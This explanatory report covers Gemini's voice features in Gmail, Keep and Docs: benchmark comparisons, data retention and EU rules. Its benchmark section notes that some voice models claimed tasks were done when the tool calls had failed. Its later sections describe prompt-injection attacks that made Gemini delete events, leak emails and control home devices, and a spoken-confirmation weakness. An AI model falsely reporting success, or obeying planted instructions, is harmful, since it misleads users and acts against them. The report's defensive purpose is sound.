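Li reported that Extended Thinking runs voice in Gemini Live, Gmail and Keep. *Tackle your to-do list with new features in our Google AI plans* (Kansal, 2026) lists voice in Gmail and Keep under the Plus plan, so Plus should be enough to get the new model in those apps. Free users may also get it through Gemini Live.

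The scores below may have little to do with the quality of drafts from Docs Live, which isn't on Li's list. Even if Docs Live uses the new model for the conversation, another model could be writing the drafts.

The voice features probably ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live between 3 and 15 September. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reported that this model powered the Gemini app's live mode when the model came out in March. Google released other audio models in August, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers models for translation and transcription, not conversation.

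Extended Thinking was still Google's latest model for live dialogue in late November. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of the company's models, has no newer one of this kind, although Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October.

### How Google's three models compare

The table gives results from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* as of mid-November. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live appears twice because its results depend heavily on how much it reasons.

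| Measure | 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (high) | 3.8 Live | 3.1 Flash Live (high) | 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 82.6 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 64.2 |
| Spoken reasoning questions (Big Bench Audio) | 97.7% | 91.7% | 96.6% | 71.3% |
| Customer service calls (τ-Voice) | 68.6% | 30.1% | 37.7% | 26.2% |
| Short tasks with real people | 89.1% | 93.2% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| Preference rating | 966 | 1074 | 1062 | 1089 |
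| Seconds before it speaks | 1.35 | 1.18 | 2.99 | 0.96 |

Extended Thinking scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3.8 Live on the long customer service calls, but Gemini 3.8 Live, the cheaper model, did slightly better on short tasks. People also preferred talking to Gemini 3.8 Live. It was rated 108 points higher, which by Artificial Analysis' formula means people would choose it over Extended Thinking about 65% of the time.

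Artificial Analysis measures response time up to the first sound, which could be "let me check". Extended Thinking starts speaking in less than half the time the older model takes at its high setting, but the answer itself may come later.

Artificial Analysis also tested Extended Thinking at its high setting, but Google could run the apps at a lower one to save time and money. The older model scored 25 points lower on spoken reasoning questions at its minimal setting than at high. Extended Thinking has no minimal setting, so its score may fall by less.

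### What the tests measure

#### Spoken reasoning questions

Big Bench Audio consists of 1,000 questions recorded in synthetic voices. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) explains that the firm adapted them from a difficult set of written questions to check whether models that work directly with speech reason less well. The questions are of four types, and Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* gives examples. In one, the speaker lists nine kinds of fruit, with one to three of each, and asks for the total, which is 14. The other types involve following walking directions, judging whether an argument is valid, and working out who is telling the truth.

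Another AI model compares each answer with the official one and marks it right or wrong. Extended Thinking scored 97.7%, missing 23 of the 1,000 questions. Several rivals scored higher, including StepAudio 3 Realtime with 99.7%, though that model took almost nine seconds to start speaking.

#### Customer service calls

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing test for text-based assistants to voice. The model plays a customer service agent for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. A second AI plays the caller, who might want to change a flight, return a purchase or sort out a bill. The model has to ask for the details it needs, follow the company's rules and make the right tool calls.

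Sierra, the AI company that designed the test, adds background noise and phone-line distortion to the caller's voice. Every two seconds, its simulator determines whether the caller should interrupt, give way or make a small sound of agreement.

A call passes only if the company's database is in the correct state at the end. A model that moves the customer to the right flight but charges the wrong card fails, even if it was polite and fluent. Extended Thinking scored 68.6%, so it failed about three calls in ten.

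Artificial Analysis has used two versions of this test and warns against comparing their scores. Version 1.0 has 278 tasks, while version 2.0 has 150 and uses a newer AI as the caller. In late November, the charts in the Chinese edition of its leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, were labeled 2.0, but the table still showed the 68.6% that Google had announced in September. It isn't clear which version produced that figure.

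#### Banking calls

The banking version, on which Extended Thinking scored 35.1%, is harder because the model has to look up the rules. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a fictional bank with roughly 700 linked documents about its accounts, cards and policies. AI agents struggled to retrieve the right documents and to reason correctly about the policies in them.

Artificial Analysis' version has 97 tasks and gives the model one attempt at each, so a score of 35.1% means 34 passes. With so few tasks, chance has a large effect on the score, and the firm's usual formula for statistical uncertainty gives a range of about 26% to 45%. The leaderboard's main table has no banking column, so it doesn't show how rivals did.

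The banking test is probably the closest of these tests to searching an inbox, because the model has to find the right document among hundreds before it can act. But bank policies are more complicated than most people's email, and the test also requires the model to apply rules, such as those on overdraft fees, which it wouldn't need to do to help a parent find a concert date.

#### Accuracy and experience together

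The software company ServiceNow developed EVA-Bench, which has 213 scenarios from three areas of business and also uses an AI as the caller. It scores accuracy and the experience of the conversation separately. *EVA-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the 12 systems ServiceNow tested scored above 0.5 out of 1 on both.

They also repeated the scenarios to measure consistency, comparing how often each system succeeded in at least one of several attempts with how often it succeeded in all of them. The median gap was 44 percentage points. A system with that gap might complete 70% of tasks in at least one attempt but only 26% in every attempt. The second figure matters more to someone who asks the same question about their inbox every morning.

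Wheatley (2026), in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Live ranked first on EVA-Bench in September. That ranking does not cover the Extended Thinking version, which is the one used in Gmail and Keep. The ranking also only compares a model with other systems, so the top model could still fail most of the tasks.

#### Short tasks with real people

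In the Speech Agent Arena, paid participants do the same task with two models, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer. One task is to book a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30 a.m., or the earliest available morning if that time is taken. Another is to order two different pizzas and a side dish for less than $45, including delivery. An AI judge then checks whether the model made the right final tool call with the right details. The firm excludes conversations where the participant didn't follow the task.

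Extended Thinking succeeded in 89.1% of these conversations. Artificial Analysis found that some models sounded as though they had completed a task when the tool call had failed, so a confident spoken confirmation is weak evidence that an email was sent.

### The overall index and newer rivals

The index score of 82.6 is an average of four results, each with equal weight. Three are the scores for spoken reasoning, customer service calls and short tasks. The fourth converts the preference rating into the share of votes the model would expect against a fixed opponent rated 800. Artificial Analysis uses the rating from when the model first qualified for the leaderboard, and working backwards from the index gives a value of about 75.0:

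(97.7 + 68.6 + 89.1 + 75.0) ÷ 4 = 82.6

An index of 82.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model completes 82.6% of tasks. The index's components have also changed since its launch. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 led with 77.2 in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but scores 73.6 on the current version.

In September, Extended Thinking had the highest score on the index, as Wheatley reported. By mid-November it was fourth.

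| Model | Index | Spoken reasoning | Customer service calls | Short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (high) | 87.1 | 98.9% | 79.9% | 92.3% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.2 | 90.1% | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (high) | 82.6 | 97.7% | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 81.3 | 97.2% | 56.5% | 94.6% |

The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 isn't quite equal. GPT-Live-1's voice model passes difficult work to a second model, called Astra in this version, and Artificial Analysis gave the voice model extra instructions to do so in the customer service test. According to the leaderboard, GPT-Live-1's result also came from a single trial.

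The ranking shows how quickly these systems are improving. The August 2025 version of OpenAI's Realtime model scores 30.4% in the same customer service column. The ranking doesn't help Gmail users choose a setting, because they can't replace Gmail's voice model with Phonic 1 or Grok.

### Why a model can answer well and still fail tasks

A test question about fruit contains everything the model needs, and the model only has to give one answer. In a customer service call, the model receives information piece by piece. It has to decide what to ask, remember the replies, choose the right tool and enter each detail exactly, all while keeping the conversation going.

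Sierra found that models most often had trouble confirming the caller's identity, and that once a model misheard a name or an email address, everything after that failed. Models also completed one part of a request and left the rest undone. Text-based reasoning agents scored about 85% on these tasks, which suggests that speech causes part of the difficulty.

Some models on the leaderboard are good at one kind of test and much weaker at the other. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus answered 99.2% of the spoken reasoning questions correctly but completed only 54.6% of the customer service calls. GPT-Live-1 with Astra answered fewer questions correctly (90.1%) but completed many more of the calls (74.5%).

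Gemini 3.1 Flash Live showed a similar split in March. It scored 90.8% on ComplexFuncBench, a test of complicated tool calls with spoken prompts, according to Google DeepMind (2026). But Google also published a score of 36.1% on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests conversations with several turns, and correct tool calls are of limited use if the model loses track of what the user asked for earlier.

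### How small errors add up

Suppose a parent asks Gemini Live to find the school's email about a concert and add the event to the calendar. The model has to understand the request, find the school's emails, choose the newest one about the concert, read the date and time correctly, and create the entry. If each of these five steps works 95% of the time, and a failure in one has no connection with failures in the others, the chance that all five work is:

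0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The parent would get the right calendar entry about 77% of the time, or roughly three times in four. Longer jobs do worse:

| Success rate for each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A small improvement in each step can therefore make a large difference to a long job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time instead of 95%, the success rate for a 20-step job rises from 36% to 82%.

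Real failures are often connected. A noisy kitchen, for example, could affect several steps in one conversation without affecting other conversations. The parent would get the right entry 95% of the time if all the failures fell in the same 5% of conversations, and 75% of the time if no two failures happened in the same conversation. The 77% is near the lower end of that range.

Checking also helps. If the parent notices and corrects half of the errors at each step, the success rate rises from 95% to 97.5% per step and from 77% to 88% for the whole job. This is a good reason to break a long request into parts and check each one, at least when a mistake would be serious.

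### What would measure success in Gmail and Docs

The 95% in this example is an assumption, so the 77% isn't an estimate of how well Gmail Live or Gemini Live works. The benchmark scores are real measurements, but of different tasks. An airline's booking system has fixed fields and one correct final state, whereas an inbox contains newsletters, forwarded messages and mail from different people with the same first name. The apps also add Google's own instructions and search tools to the model, and those could affect performance as much as the model itself.

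The real success rate could be higher or lower than the benchmarks suggest. Most questions to Gmail Live are probably shorter than a customer service call, and users don't have to verify their identity. But the correct date may be in an image that Gemini can't read. *DuplexWorld* (2026) tries to make voice tests more like everyday use, with 156 scenarios and 3,825 scored conversations, but five of its six settings are businesses and the sixth is navigation.

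A useful test of Gmail would start with a set of invented inboxes, so that the testers know everything in them. The testers would write a few hundred requests, such as "When is the next school event?" and "Archive the two delivery notices", and decide in advance the correct answer or final state of the inbox for each. People with different accents would then speak the requests to the actual app on a phone, some in noisy rooms.

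After each request, the testers would compare the whole inbox with the expected result, because checking only the requested messages would miss a receipt the app had deleted by mistake. They would repeat each request several times and report how often it worked once and how often it worked every time. They would also type the same requests to see how many errors came from using speech.

Docs needs a different test, because a proposal has no single correct version. Testers could give speakers a list of facts to mention, including some uncertain ones, such as "the hall, if Siobhan can get it". They would then count, in the draft, the facts that appear correctly, the uncertain facts stated as certain, and the claims the speaker never made. The people counting shouldn't know which tool produced each draft.

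Both tests need many examples. If Gmail Live handled 180 of 200 different requests correctly, its true success rate on similar requests would probably be between 85% and 93%. If it handled 18 of 20 correctly, its score would also be 90%, but the likely range would be much wider, from 70% to 97%.

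## Personal data, European rules and malicious messages

When someone asks Gemini Live about an email, part of that email can end up outside Gmail. Suppose a woman asks, "What did the clinic say about my blood test?" and Gemini reads her the result. Google then has a recording of the conversation and a transcript that includes the answer. It handles the transcript under different terms from the email, and the terms change again if she asks in Gmail Live or uses a work account.

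### What Gemini can read and what Google keeps

On a personal account, Gemini can fetch emails, files, calendar events, photos and videos from connected apps. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, also lists the user's general location and, on phones, contacts, call logs and message logs among the data Gemini may collect.

How long Google keeps a conversation depends mainly on the "Keep activity" setting, which is on by default for adults. While it is on, Google saves the audio and transcripts of Gemini Live conversations for 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. If the user turns the setting off, Google keeps new conversations for 72 hours, but Gemini can no longer use Gmail or the other Workspace apps.

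Google uses saved transcripts to improve its services, including by training AI models. It uses audio for this only if the user turns on a separate setting, which also covers recordings Google has already saved.

Thurrott's *Google Gemini Can Now Be Personalized Using Data From Google Apps* quotes Google's assurance that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox", only on limited information such as prompts and responses. But the response in this example contains the test result, so private information from an email could reach the training data even if the email itself doesn't.

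Human reviewers also read some of the conversations to judge the quality of Gemini's answers and suggest better ones. Google separates a conversation from the user's account before sending it to an outside company, though a name spoken in it could still identify someone. Google keeps reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Turning off the Keep activity setting stops reviews meant to improve the product, but people may still read conversations for safety reasons.

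Even when the Keep activity setting is off, if a user sends feedback, Google can collect the last 24 hours of their chats, including content from connected apps, and store it for up to three years. Feedback about a wrong answer could therefore include the email Gemini used to produce that answer.

Google doesn't currently use Gemini chats to choose advertisements.

### How the voice modes and work accounts differ

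The terms are stricter for Gemini inside Gmail and Docs. In *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google promises subscribers that it won't use their content in these apps to train generative AI models, or store prompts and responses without permission. These terms should cover Gmail Live and Docs Live, although Google doesn't name them or mention audio recordings there.

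Keep isn't on that list of apps. Google's broader promise not to train outside AI models on Workspace data without permission should still protect the notes, but how long Google stores what someone says to Keep Live is less clear. Separate terms apply to anyone testing unfinished features through Google Workspace Experiments.

For Workspace business accounts, Google promises that it will not let people review an organisation's content without permission, and that it will not use that content to train models outside the organisation without permission. Administrators decide how long to keep conversations.

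| Where the conversation takes place | How long Google keeps it | Human review | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, personal account | 18 months by default | Some conversations | Transcripts by default; audio only if the user agrees |
| Gemini in Gmail or Docs, personal account | Not stored without permission | Not specified | No |
| Gemini app, business account | 18 months by default; administrators can choose 3 or 36 | Only with permission | Only with permission |
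| Gemini in Gmail or Docs, business account | From about three months to indefinitely, set by the administrator | Only with permission | Only with permission |

The woman with the blood test would therefore do better to ask in Gmail Live, if she has it. The answer would be the same, but Google's terms rule out using it for training.

A business account doesn't make a conversation private from the employer. Colleagues can't see an employee's prompts, even in a shared document, but administrators have audit logs of how people use Gemini. A personal account is a better choice for personal medical questions.

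### Deleting a conversation

Users can delete a single conversation, or everything from a chosen period, in Gemini Apps activity. According to Google, deleting a Gemini Live chat there also removes its audio and transcript. With a work or school account, the administrator controls these settings, and Google warns that employees may not be able to see how long their chats are kept.

To remove the test result from both Gmail and Gemini, the woman has to delete the email and the conversation separately, because deleting one doesn't delete the other. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete past conversations either. Even after she deletes both, Gemini may take several days to stop using information from the email.

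If Memory is on, she can ask "What do you know about me?" to see Gemini's summary of her, then edit or delete parts of it.

Spark stores more information because it works with websites and files. Its remote browser saves cookies that keep the user signed in, and its remote computer may contain files with private details from connected apps. Users can delete this data in the Task settings, and doing so also signs them out of every website in the remote browser.

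### Speaking where other people can hear

The simplest privacy risk is that someone nearby hears the answer. If a user asks "What's new in my inbox?", Gemini could read out a job offer, a debt reminder or an email from a clinic, and the user won't know which until it has started reading. Earphones keep the answer private, but other people can still hear the question, so it is better to type in an office or on a train.

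When somebody walks in, Hold is the right button to use, rather than Mute. It is safer to end the conversation before leaving the phone unattended, because locking the phone may not stop the conversation and another person might be able to ask the next question.

The microphone can also pick up people who never agreed to take part. Google asks users to get permission before recording others in a Live chat. Gemini may start by accident if it hears a sound like "Hey Google", and a recording can begin a few seconds before the phrase.

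### How organisations limit what Gemini can read

Gemini can read only what the employee has permission to open, but many employees can open old files they don't know exist. A question like "What do we pay contractors?" could turn up a salary spreadsheet that somebody shared with the whole company years ago.

Administrators can stop Gemini from searching Gmail, Drive, Calendar or Chat. These sources are on by default, and a change can take up to 48 hours to apply, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026). Even with Drive turned off, Gemini can still read a file that an employee links to or has open.

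A file's owner can stop people from downloading, copying or printing it. Gemini then can't read the file for those people, even if they can open it themselves, according to Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data*. Organisations can apply this restriction automatically to files that contain, for example, salaries or bank details. They can also use client-side encryption, which prevents Google's systems from reading a file's contents.

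Gemini also doesn't search delegated inboxes. An assistant who manages a director's email can open the director's messages in Gmail, but Gemini will search only the assistant's own messages. If the assistant asks "When does the director land?", Gemini may not find the flight confirmation.

When Gemini isn't allowed to read a file, it may fail to answer or leave the file out, which can look like an ordinary mistake. A spoken reply such as "I couldn't find anything about the budget" could mean that the file doesn't exist or that Gemini can't read it. The employee can check by opening the file. If it opens but the download option is missing, the owner's restriction is probably the reason. If other files are also missing from Gemini's answers, the administrator may have turned off the source.

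In the Gemini app, one blocked service can also stop an entire request. In Google's example, a user asks for a calendar event and a reminder, but their organisation has turned off Tasks. Gemini creates neither, even though Calendar works. Asking for one action at a time avoids this.

If people outside the organisation can open a document, the Gemini side panel won't draw on the company's Gmail or Drive by default, and a banner warns that outsiders may see AI-generated text. The employee can override the default.

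### Messages written for the assistant

Permissions control which messages Gemini can open, but anyone who knows a person's email address can put text in their inbox. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants text in an email, invitation or file, written so that the AI treats it as an instruction.

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of the email as text, and has to identify which parts are instructions. People do this easily: if a stranger writes to ask them for a bank statement, they know the request comes from the stranger. A model may get this wrong, and Gemini has access that the stranger lacks, such as to the user's calendar.

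Knowing the sender doesn't remove the risk. *The Devil is in the Context*, a November 2026 classification of these attacks, stresses that even a trusted source has authority only within the task the user has set. If a school's email asks parents to reply by 3 p.m., Gemini should report the deadline, but the email doesn't give it permission to reply. A colleague's document may also contain text copied from a stranger's website.

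### The 2025 tests on Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that this could work against products people were already using. They tested the Gemini web app, the mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They sent emails, calendar invitations and shared documents containing planted text, then asked the assistant ordinary questions about their messages or meetings.

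The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks. In some, Gemini gave the user false or offensive information. In others, it deleted calendar events, exposed private emails, started a video stream or operated home devices, such as a boiler and windows.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high risk or worse. The figure doesn't mean that 73% of attacks succeed. They adapted a method for assessing the security of cars, which combines the likely harm with how easy an attack would be. For ease, they scored six factors from 0 to 3 and took the average. Consider an attack that needs a laptop, no special skill, the victim's email address and less than a day's work, and that can happen at any time when the victim asks about recent emails. Its score would be:

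(3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". At that level, even moderate harm, such as revealing which neighbourhood someone is in, makes the overall risk high. The 73% therefore depends heavily on the researchers' judgement that the attacks were easy, and doesn't measure how often criminals used them.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added more confirmation requests, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions. The researchers took these defences into account and lowered their risk rating to between very low and medium. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all 14 attacks working.

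The tests predate the voice control of Gmail that Google added in August 2026. They also used older models, so they can't show how often such a message would work on Gemini today.

### Google's defences

In June 2025 Google described five layers of protection, so an attack that gets past one may still be stopped by another. Separate AI models scan emails and files for malicious instructions. Added instructions direct Gemini to keep to the user's request. Gemini also removes suspicious links from its answers, asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, and notifies users when it has blocked something.

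*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains how Google keeps these defences up to date. Its staff, automated programs and paid outside researchers look for new attacks. Google then generates variations of each one, uses some to retrain its defences and holds others back for testing. It simulates attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without a defence to measure how much difference the defence makes.

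Gavish reports that Gemini has become better at ignoring planted instructions, but doesn't publish a success rate. He also writes that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". The missing number matters because attackers can keep trying. If the defences stopped 99% of malicious messages and each message had an independent chance of getting through, someone who received 50 would have about a 40% chance that at least one worked:

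1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40

When Gemini detects a suspicious message, it may refuse to answer, or leave the message out and answer from the rest. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* describes a warning notification in the Gemini app, and Google describes similar warnings in Gmail and Docs. Google doesn't explain in either description whether a voice mode reads the warning aloud. Someone listening to a summary while cooking could miss the warning and not realise the summary is incomplete.

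Users can also reduce the risk themselves:

- Ask about a particular sender or subject. "Summarise everything in my inbox" makes Gemini read every stranger's message as well.
- Disconnect apps that Gemini doesn't need, so a planted instruction has less to work with.
- Choose "Allow once" when Gemini asks for permission to take an action. "Always allow" removes the chance to notice a strange request next time.
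- Refuse any action that doesn't match the request. A question about a school concert shouldn't lead to a request to share a file.
- Report suspicious emails in Gmail as phishing.

### Is a spoken "yes" a weaker safeguard?

Confirmation works only if people know what they are approving. On a screen, a user can read the recipient's address, open the original email and take time to think, but in a spoken conversation the user hears a short question and is expected to answer quickly. The question may also sound harmless if the planted text has influenced how Gemini phrases it.

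The security company SafeBreach found a weakness of this kind in its research on misleading phone notifications, which Fadilpašić (2026) covered in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026) reported that a user who said "yes" to Gemini could approve something it had never read aloud. SafeBreach told Google in August 2025, and Google improved its detection that November. The attack may no longer work, but it shows that the spoken and written versions of a request can differ in important ways.

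A screen doesn't fully solve the problem either. People often tap "Allow" without reading, and planted text may be invisible in the normal view of an email. *The Devil is in the Context* argues that inspecting the source protects people only if the screen shows them the same content the AI received. Attackers can also split an instruction across several items, so one source email may look harmless on its own.

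Voice is still weaker when the phone is in a pocket, because the user can't check anything. Gmail Live carries less risk because it shows its source emails on the screen and, since it is a search tool, a planted instruction can trigger little. Confirmations matter more in Gemini Live because it can also take actions.

A safer design would build the confirmation question from the action Gemini is about to take. Listeners can judge what they are approving if they hear "Send the file Budget 2026 to an address outside your company?" rather than "Shall I go ahead?" Until users know that Gemini always words its questions this way, it is safer for them to approve payments, shared files and messages to new contacts on the screen.

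### European rules on combining data

The Digital Markets Act is a European Union law that places extra obligations on the largest technology companies. Under Article 5(2), Google needs a user's specific consent before it can use personal data from a service covered by the law in another service that it provides separately, as The Next Web explained in August. Google needs the same consent to combine the data, or to use data from its other services in a covered one.

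The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists Search, YouTube, Maps, Chrome and Android among the covered services, but not Gmail, Photos or Gemini. Gemini would therefore need this consent to use someone's YouTube history, but probably not to use their Gmail. The GDPR, Europe's general data protection law, applies in both cases.

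Google says that users choose to connect their apps and that Gemini doesn't use them otherwise. Whether this choice counts as specific consent depends partly on what else users must accept to make it. A European who connects Gmail to find a gate number must also leave the "Keep activity" setting on, which lets Google use the transcripts to train its models. Google's legal basis for that training is "legitimate interests", which doesn't require consent under the GDPR. It does ask for consent before using audio recordings to improve its services. One could reasonably argue that connecting an app shows agreement to the search but not to everything Google does with the transcript afterwards.

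Google doesn't currently offer Personal Intelligence in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Google says Workspace's smart features are off by default in those places and in Japan, so users there have to turn them on. Users elsewhere may have to turn them off if they don't want them.

### Rival assistants on Android

The same law will give people in the EU more choice of assistant. On 16 July 2026, the Commission adopted a binding decision that requires Google to give competing AI services free access to 11 Android features that Gemini can already use. The Next Web wrongly described this obligation as a settlement. Google must comply in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The Commission expects users to start noticing the changes in July.

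According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, users will be able to start a rival assistant with a spoken phrase, as they can with "Hey Google", and ask it to draft and send an email. Google must open Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Docs to these assistants through Android, but Sheets and Keep aren't on the list. Google has longer, until 1 August 2028, to let users start several assistants on the same phone, each with its own spoken phrase.

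The decision covers Android, so it doesn't give iPhone owners the same access. It also doesn't require Google to release Gmail Live or Spark in Europe.

Rivals will need certification for five of the most sensitive features, including taking actions inside apps. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this because it gives Google some control over which competitors get access. The Commission has limited that control by allowing independent organisations to certify assistants too, requiring each assessment to finish within four weeks, and barring Google from adding commercial conditions.

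Some checking is justified, because a rival assistant that reads Gmail will face the same planted messages as Gemini and may have weaker defences. But unnecessarily strict rules could keep out good competitors. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, which will give a first indication of how strict it intends to be. Google's limits on storage and training won't apply to the copies of emails that another company receives, so users who switch will need to read that company's privacy terms.
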